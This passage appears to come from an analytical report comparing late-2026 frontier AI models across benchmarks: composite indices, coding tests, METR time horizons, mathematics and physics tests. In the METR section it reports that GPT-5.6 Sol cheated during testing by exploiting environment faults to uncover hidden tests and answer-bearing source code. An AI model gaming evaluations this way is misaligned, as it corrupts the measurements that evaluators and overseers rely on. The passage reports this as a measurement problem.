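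Some lead changes were narrow. Opus 5 passed Fable 5 in July by 61 to 60, which Artificial Analysis treated as effectively a tie.

Twice, most customers couldn't use the leading model. Fable 5 took first place on 9 June, but Artificial Analysis listed it as unavailable a week later. That left Claude Opus 4.8 as the highest-scoring model available, with 56 points to Fable 5's 60. Only selected users had access to Carbon in late October. Google opened it to everyone on 10 November, a day after Fable 5.2 had taken over first place, so Carbon never led among models that anybody could buy.

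The leading company has changed less often than the leading model. Since 9 June, an Anthropic model has been first or joint first on the index except for the twelve days when Carbon led. Five different Anthropic models have held that position, with first place moving back and forth between the Fable and Opus lines.

### First overall with three wins out of nine

When version 5 appeared, Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Opus 5.5 had the best result in only three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led the other six between them. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon scored 59 and came first in four evaluations.

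| Evaluation | Leader on 27 October | Leader on 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| GDP.pdf | Muse Wonder (33%) | Muse Wonder |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra (63%) | Gemini 4 Carbon |
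| CritPt v2, hard subset | GPT-6 Astra (72%) | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) |
| HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) | Gemini 4 Carbon |

The number of tests a model wins is a poor guide to its total score, partly because the tests have different weights. Opus 5.5's three wins covered 40% of the index, while Argon's single win was on a test worth 5%. Margins matter too. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored only 46 overall, and it got 37% on HLE-Diamond compared with Opus 5.5's 68%. Opus 5.5 scored well enough on every test to make up for the ones it lost.

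Carbon's lead was similarly uneven. It was first in science and factual knowledge but not in coding or most office work. Its AA-Briefcase rating of 1609 was below those of Muse Wonder, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader, Sonnet 5.5.

The November releases changed which models ranked first, but no model led every benchmark. Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, while Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science. Google remained strong elsewhere. In Anthropic's own results, Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on business workflows, and Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf, about as high as any model has. However, Neon got that score at high effort, and it scored 28.0% at its top setting, which was the one used for its total of 61.

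Fable 5.2 therefore leads on average but not in every domain.

### How the choice of tests changes the order

Models' ranks on a composite index can change when the index is revised, even if the models haven't changed. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first on its index, with a score of 66. Two days later, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra entered at 61, no higher than OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. After two revisions of the index within a week, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

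The first revision, version 4.2, came out on 4 September. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the best models were already scoring near the maximum. It added AA-Briefcase with a weight of 15% and GDP.pdf with 10%. Version 4.3 then replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and an older edition of Terminal-Bench with a new one. Total scores fell because the new tests were harder.

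Fable 5.1 lost thirteen points and GPT-6 Astra only eight, which suggests that the new mix of tests suited Astra better. Artificial Analysis had found Astra strong on some of the added tests. It led AutomationBench-AA with 69% and rated about 90 Elo above GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase. But AutomationBench-AA makes up only 5% of the index, so it can explain only a small part of the difference between the two losses.

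The tests needed changing because an index made of saturated benchmarks can't separate the best models, and benchmarks now saturate quickly. Voss (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* that frontier models all score above 88% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. Artificial Analysis had held back updates to keep its index stable through the summer's releases, but in September it decided that frontier models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.

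Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 57 in February, but by 30 September it had 30, according to Artificial Analysis. Even small technical updates shift the scores. Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained two points between late July and early September, most likely because Artificial Analysis had changed the models that grade several of the tests. The firm now publishes a separate Progress Index, which tracks progress over time on one continuous scale.

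The gaps between models also depend on the index version. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader under version 4.3 and twelve points behind under version 5. The gap widened because two of the new tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, were the model's weakest. An estimate of how far open-weight models lag, based on the index, would therefore have changed considerably within a few weeks.

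Weights alone can also change which model leads, as the invented scores in the first section showed. When two models are closer together, a modest change is enough:

| | Coding | Reasoning | Tool use | Equal weights | Coding counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Model B | 55 | 62 | 66 | 61.0 | 59.5 |

With equal weights, B wins by a point. If coding counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A wins by half a point. A overtakes B when the weight of coding passes four ninths, or about 44%. The data give no reason to prefer a weight of 50% to one of 40%. A software company and a law firm could reasonably choose different weights, and each could be right about which model is best for its own work.

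The real index is about as sensitive to its category weights. When version 5 launched, GPT-6 Astra led Opus 5.5 by roughly seven points in science but trailed it by one point overall. Raising the weight of science from a quarter to somewhat more than a third, with the other categories sharing the rest equally, would have put Astra in front. The exact threshold is uncertain, partly because Artificial Analysis rounds its totals and partly because Astra's best physics result came at high effort instead of max.

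### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average needs every model to take every test. That is impractical over several years, because old models never attempted the new benchmarks and companies stop running the old ones. Epoch AI's index avoids the problem by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

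score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The curve flattens towards 0% and 100%, as real benchmark scores do.

For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for a model with an ability of 150, 73% for one with 160 and 88% for one with 170. If the difficulty were 170 and the slope the same, the weakest model would score 12% and the strongest 50%.

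Only the scores are known, so a computer has to estimate every ability, difficulty and slope from them. It starts with guesses, compares the predicted scores with the real ones, and adjusts all the guesses to shrink the squared errors. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models' results link their tests. If a strong model gets a low score on a new benchmark, the fit explains the low score mostly by the benchmark's difficulty, since the model did well elsewhere.

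The formula alone doesn't fix the scale, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. A 20-point gap between any two models is therefore as large as the gap between these two.

This method has no chosen weights, but some benchmarks still influence the result more than others. For example, two models with abilities of 164 and 166 have predicted scores of about 47.5% and 52.5%, five points apart, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1. If the difficulty is 130 instead, both models score about 97%, and the half-point gap is too small to tell them apart reliably. Saturated benchmarks therefore lose their influence on the top of the ranking even if nobody removes them.

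The choice of benchmarks still matters. If most of the hard tests in the collection were in mathematics, a model that was unusually good at mathematics would get a high overall ability score. The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe each model's ability, which means assuming that models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others.

The two indices treat a model's settings differently. Artificial Analysis scores Opus 5.5 separately at low and max effort. Since early 2026, according to Aigazine, Epoch has used each model's best result across all its settings. This keeps the ranking simple, but it can favour a model that evaluators have tried in many settings, because one of them may score well by luck.

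GPT-6 Astra led this index after its release in September 2026, scoring 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch also scores some domains separately. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. The leader of this index therefore trailed in one of the domains that matter most here, as Opus 5.5 did on the other index a few weeks later.

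Astra's two-point lead is small, and it would be unwise to call it clear. It is a tenth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With a slope of 0.1, two points change the predicted score on a benchmark by at most five percentage points. Epoch estimates an error range for each score by repeating the fit on resampled data, and the range tends to be wide for a new model tested on only a few benchmarks.

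Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models took over the top two places on Epoch's index in November. The same two models lead the Artificial Analysis index, which uses a different method and different benchmarks.

### GDPx and the reversed order

SemiAnalysis launched GDPx at the beginning of November 2026. It has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialised data companies, in eleven domains:

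- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- biology and cybersecurity
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- software engineering
- recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop better AI
- alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields in *GDPx* because they believe the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from those where very capable models are worth their high price. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. *GDPx* is therefore, by design, not a sample of ordinary work.

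The GDPx tasks are very hard. Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. Carbon was fifth with 10.9% and Neon sixth with 10.1%.

The mix of subjects may explain the reversal. Coding makes up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index, while software engineering is one of eleven GDPx domains. Kan and colleagues consider Astra bad at software engineering, so a test with less of it should suit Astra better. Several other GDPx domains, such as chip design and trading, have no close counterpart in the Artificial Analysis index.

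Safety filters also affect rankings. Artificial Analysis tests Fable models with the fallback switched on, so another model answers when the filters block a question. When it tested Fable 5 in June, it reported that Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. On GDPx, a refusal lowers the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article comparing several independent tests of Fable 5, found that the model ranked at or near the top when the fallback answered for it, but dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures.

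GPT-6.2 Astra also has filters, and the model itself sometimes refuses a task. Kan and colleagues suspect that Neon came first in biology only because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more often.

To deal with this, Kan and colleagues published a second leaderboard that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three domains where the filters sometimes intervene. It also gives partial credit, whereas the main leaderboard grades law and finance tasks all-or-nothing. OpenAI still ranks first, so refusals can't be the whole reason for the reversal. But because the second leaderboard changes both the domains and the grading, it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

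Kan and colleagues think a reader could defend either version as correct. A filter makes a model less useful to a biologist, but a refusal reveals little about what the model could have done. The main leaderboard is more relevant to the question of which product leads.

Chance is a third possible explanation for the gap. If every task counts equally, Astra's lead of 2.9 percentage points over Fable 5.2 amounts to six tasks out of 206. Each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and if the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of nearly 4 points. A slightly different set of tasks could easily have put Fable 5.2 first. GDPx is better evidence that the two models are close than that Astra is ahead.

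The evidence that Astra and Fable are ahead of Google's Neon is stronger on GDPx than on the Artificial Analysis index. Kan and colleagues describe Astra and Fable as decisively above all other models on GDPx, where Astra's score is nearly twice Neon's. On the Artificial Analysis index, Neon is one point behind Astra. GDPx may be separating models on problems too hard for most of them, as its makers intended. But Neon's weaker result also reflects the domains SemiAnalysis picked for their commercial value, and a customer with simpler work might not notice the difference.

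## Coding tests

No single model leads the main coding tests. From September to December 2026, two Anthropic models between them came first or joint first on four of the five tests below, and a Moonshot AI model won the fifth.

| Test | What counts as success | Leader | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A change that a project's maintainers would accept | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) | October |
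| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A technical job in a terminal that passes all its checks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) | October |
| Coding Agent Index | A high average on three tests | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (62) | September |
| Real-SWE | A working change to a company's private code | Claude Fable 5.1 (38.8%) | September |
| FrontierCS 2 | Code that beats the original from a research paper | Claude Opus 5.5 (28 of 48) | December |

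Most of these results are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra would probably change little, since it did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index. Fable 5.2 could change more, since it scores six points above Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. However, coding is only a quarter of that index, so the difference may come from the other parts. Fable 5.2's results would also depend on the effort setting. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reports that the model is less effective at medium and low effort.

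### FrontierCode

An open-source project has maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project's code. Older coding benchmarks only run tests on a model's work, and a change can pass every test and still be too clumsy for a maintainer to merge. Cognition built FrontierCode to measure the difference. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the original version, for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The grading combines several kinds of check:

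- Hidden tests show whether the software now behaves correctly. If the agent chose different function names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit.
- The agent's own tests run on the original, faulty code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't caught the fault.
- Limits on files and lines catch changes that stray beyond the task.
- A language model judges style and design against written criteria.

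Maintainers mark each criterion as blocking or non-blocking, and a change that fails one blocking criterion scores zero. In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The change failed even though the output was identical, because if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, part of the warning would go to the wrong place.

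Under Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a change that meets all the blocking criteria scores between 70% and 100%, depending on how well it meets the other criteria. Opus 5.5's score of 46% therefore means that between 46% and 66% of its attempts were good enough to merge.

Version 2.0, from 27 October, has 132 private tasks. The reference solutions change 67% more files than in version 1.1, and the tasks now include security patches and performance improvements. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for both versions:

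| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

Argon was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version and is 19 points behind on the new one. The harder tasks separated two models from the rest but barely from each other.

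Cognition sells coding models, including SWE-2, so it has an interest in how its benchmark ranks them. But SWE-2 lost more points than any other model in the table, which makes it hard to argue that Cognition designed version 2.0 to favor its own model. Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks in its own harness and got almost the same result at the top, with Opus 5.5 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all at 42%. The benchmark has 132 tasks, so a four-point difference is not a clear lead.

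### Terminal-Bench

In Terminal-Bench, an agent gets a written task and a computer with a terminal. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Judging by their names, one involves repairing a payments pipeline, another moving a live database, and another designing an impeller in a mechanical drawing program. Automatic checks decide whether the agent succeeded, and style doesn't count. Terminal-Bench therefore measures tool use about as much as programming, although Artificial Analysis counts it as coding.

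The previous edition, version 2.1, had become too easy. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on both editions, and six of them scored between 88% and 93% on version 2.1. SWE-2, which Cognition made by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3, came first with 92.8%. On version 4.0 it scored 27.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. The old edition's results alone would have suggested that the specialist model had caught up with the general ones.

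Artificial Analysis ran each of the 66 jobs three times in September and found a wider gap between the two leaders. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, a difference of about five jobs. The harness may explain some of the disagreement with Cognition. According to the newsletter The Code, Artificial Analysis used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works with any model. Astra scored 56% when the firm ran it in OpenAI's own Codex harness.

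By late October Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken them all with 67%, a large jump from the 21.5% its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored in Cognition's September comparison. But the best open-weight model on FrontierCode 2.0 was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 28%, so K3.1 Pro can't have scored more than that. The winner of one of the two coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index was therefore at least 18 points behind the leader on the other. Since the two tests have different leaders, one model can hardly be said to lead in every domain unless one of the tests is first chosen as the measure of coding.

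Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro mainly for terminal work. Terminal-Bench's jobs and solutions are public, while FrontierCode's are private, so Moonshot could also have trained on Terminal-Bench's, but this isn't evidence that it did. In November, Artificial Analysis moved its Coding Agent Index to version 4.1, which keeps the same 66 jobs but has checks that are harder to cheat and less likely to reject a valid solution. The 67% comes from the older checks.

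### The Coding Agent Index

Programmers usually use a model through a product such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, in which the company has fitted the software around the model, called the harness, to that model. Artificial Analysis therefore scores combinations of model, harness and settings in its Coding Agent Index. The scores are useful for choosing a product, but a high score could be due to the harness rather than the model.

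The current version, 2.1, is the plain average of three tests: FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. SWE-Atlas-QnA has 124 questions about how existing code works. The agent has to trace the code and explain what it does without changing any files. A language model checks each answer against a list of facts, and the answer fails if it misses any of them.

There are about ten facts per question, so small differences in thoroughness have large effects. If a model includes each fact with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it gives a complete answer about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If the probability is 92.5%, that falls to about 46%. This 14-point drop is as large as the decline from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol on this test. That decline alone would have lowered Sol's average across the three tests by almost 5 points. The average fell by only 3, so Sol must have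 improved slightly on the other two tests.

On 9 September, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code tied for first place with an average of 62 across three coding tests, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 60 (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra cost about 40% less per task. It scored 56% on Terminal-Bench, 62% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 68% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs that was then part of the average. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72% on DeepSWE, above Astra, but finished seven points behind it overall.

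Artificial Analysis has since replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode. The index has gone through eight versions since May, so the September tie is weak evidence of how the models rank under the current rules. GPT-6.2 Astra made no progress on the index, so OpenAI's November improvements appear to have been in other fields, such as science, where Artificial Analysis found the model strong.

### Private company code and research code

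The code inside most companies differs from open-source projects in that much of the difficulty lies in business rules that nobody wrote down in one place. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from private code that the firm licensed from companies. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside service based on the customer's address, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers must never pay tax. The agent has to find out how the existing code handles each case, repair it and make sure it sends settled sales back to the tax service.

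Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each task, 640 runs in all.

| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
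| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

Each model had 80 of the test's 640 runs, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in four more than Astra. The runs covered only ten different problems, and a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again, so repeats add less information than new problems would. Fable's score has a standard error of somewhere between 5 and 15 points, depending on how strongly the repeats resemble each other. The test is too small to show that Fable is better than Astra, or even that Astra is better than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

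Specific Labs has invested in licensing private code, so it benefits if AI companies come to see such code as the test that matters. This is a reason to be cautious about its claim that other benchmarks miss the real difficulty, but less of a reason to distrust its ranking of the models, because it has no obvious stake in whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher.

FrontierCS 2, which Berkeley researchers released in December, is larger and more recent. They deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 published computer science papers. An agent gets five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperforms the original. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 24 and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

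Argon was far behind Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0 but almost level with it on FrontierCS 2, possibly because FrontierCS 2 compares how well the code performs, while FrontierCode also requires it to follow a project's conventions. Google's models may be better at solving hard technical problems than at fitting the solutions into someone else's code.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Length here means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

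1. Pay professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR relies on expert estimates instead.
2. Run the model six times on every task and record each success or failure.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If a task takes a person time t, it can be written as

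P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%, so h is its 50% time horizon. The exponent k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the estimates from METR's data file, which METR last updated in May 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
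|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |

Opus 4.6 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at the 50% success level but behind it at 80%. For a task that takes a person ten hours, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 53% chance of success and Gemini about 40%. For a one-hour task, it gives Gemini 85% and Opus 81%. Customers could therefore prefer different models depending on whether they need reliable results on short tasks or occasional success on long ones. However, the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the data don't firmly establish either advantage.

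The uncertainty ranges are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder noted, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. The results also depend on the analysis. A correction that METR made in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error should affect all models similarly, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute figures than for the ranking.

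The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

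GPT-5.6 Sol can't be reliably compared with the other models because it sometimes cheated when METR tested it in June. It exploited faults in the test environment, for example to uncover hidden tests or source code containing the expected answer. Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR (2026) doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, so Sol could rank below Opus 4.6 or far above every model in the table.

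On 20 November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That is a large advance on the May figures, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with its current rivals. The models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

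### How grading changes the winner

Differences between tests could be due to their tasks, their harnesses or their grading. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench isolates the grading, because it scores the same work in two ways. The basic solve rate counts solutions that work. The "tasteful" rate also takes account of design preferences and a separate judgment of the code's quality. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives both rates for four models in July:

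| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads by ten points on one measure but ranks last of the four models on the other. A company that needs a script to run once might reasonably choose it, but a team that will maintain the code for years would probably prefer Fable 5.

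Later results don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI's models are better at writing code that works and Anthropic's at writing code that people like. In September GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 53.3% to 50.9% on FrontierCode 1.1, where maintainers set the standard. In December Opus 5.5 beat Astra on FrontierCS 2, where the code only had to outperform the original.

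## Reasoning tests in mathematics, science and unfamiliar puzzles

Anthropic and OpenAI split the lead on the main reasoning tests. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in research physics and on a set of expert questions, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led in scientific research workflows. The best-known mathematics test is now too easy to show which company's models are better.

| Test | What the model does | Top scores on 27 October | First on 17 November |
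|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research physics problems, with code | GPT-6 Astra 72%, GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, Claude Opus 5.5 61% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions without tools | Claude Opus 5.5 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64%, Claude Fable 5.1 60% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research work in a terminal | GPT-6 Astra 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 59%, GPT-6.1 Sol 58% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

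All these results come from Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Fable 5.2 on CritPt and HLE-Diamond.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, most of them private. Version 2, from June 2026, has 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, according to the website systems-analysis.ru. Two of them are public and don't count toward the main score, so each of the other 41 is worth about 2.4 percentage points.

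Models can search the web and run code during the test. Epoch AI considers searching fair on *FrontierMath Tier 4* because the problems themselves aren't online.

The best score on FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On version 2 of the test, Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8% for Fable 5.1. Scores from before and after June come from somewhat different sets of problems, but that can't explain most of the rise.

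In September, Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems and Fable 5.1 solved 36. If Fable 5.1 also missed the one that Astra missed, the models differed on four problems, and Astra solved all four. If the models were equally good, one or the other would solve all four by chance about one time in eight, so the ten-point gap is not a clear lead. Luck also affects which problems a model solves. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

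The test is now saturated, and a new model can beat Astra by at most one problem. Suppose one model would solve 99% of problems this hard and another 95%. The second would fail five times as often, but on 41 problems it would miss only one or two more on average, and chance could easily hide that difference.

A saturated test such as GPQA Diamond can be misleading. OpenAI lists six models with scores between 92.6% and 96.0% on its 198 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about three more questions correctly than Fable 5.1. But on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 40% of its attempts at research tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12.4%.

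Top models are also approaching the maximum score on tests of unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic score between 89% and 95%. On the newer, interactive ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

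### Research physics

CritPt, pronounced "critical point", tests models on unpublished physics problems at the level of a new researcher's first projects. The model has to combine existing methods in a way that no paper has. Experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each problem, according to Epoch AI. The answers are formulas, arrays of numbers or Python functions, which are much harder to guess than the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options.

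Version 2 lets models write and run code on a computer without internet access. It has 70 problems. For its index, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts, and it gives each model five attempts at each of the remaining 40.

In October, GPT-6 Astra led Opus 5.5 by 11 points, or between four and five of the 40 problems. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores on 40 problems has a standard error of about 10 points. Astra's 11-point lead could therefore be due to chance, but its 27-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 45%, is too large for chance to explain.

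Running code seems to raise scores a great deal. Artificial Analysis also runs the original version of the test, without tools, and its *CritPt Benchmark* gives the top score on that version as 35.7%. That is half of what GPT-6 Astra scored on version 2, even though the hard subset leaves out the easiest problems. Changes to the problems may explain part of the difference. Fable 5.2 leads both versions, so its lead in physics probably doesn't depend on using code well.

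That lead is recent. In July, Artificial Analysis found Opus 5 and Fable 5 level with each other on the original test, both behind three OpenAI models.

### Expert questions

HLE-Diamond is a shorter, cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from questions that experts submitted for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the selection:

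1. Run each of more than 70,000 submissions past several frontier models, and keep the questions that they fail. About 13,000 passed.
2. Have reviewers with graduate degrees pick the best.
3. Remove questions with errors, and those that a web search easily answers.

The final version of the exam had 2,500 questions. Some errors remain in any exam this specialised, creating what Scale Labs calls a noise ceiling. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, for example, a perfect model would score about 95%. Scale Labs also cautions that a high score alone would not show that a model can do research independently.

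In October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond. On the knowledge half, Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%. Opus 5.5's four-point lead in the total score therefore came entirely from the knowledge half and did not show better reasoning. Fable 5.2's current lead may have the same cause, since it also recalls the most facts on AA-Omniscience.

The models' ranking also depends on the version of the exam. In OpenAI's September results for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools, Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.0% to 57.2%. On HLE-Diamond, without tools, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 64% to 60%.

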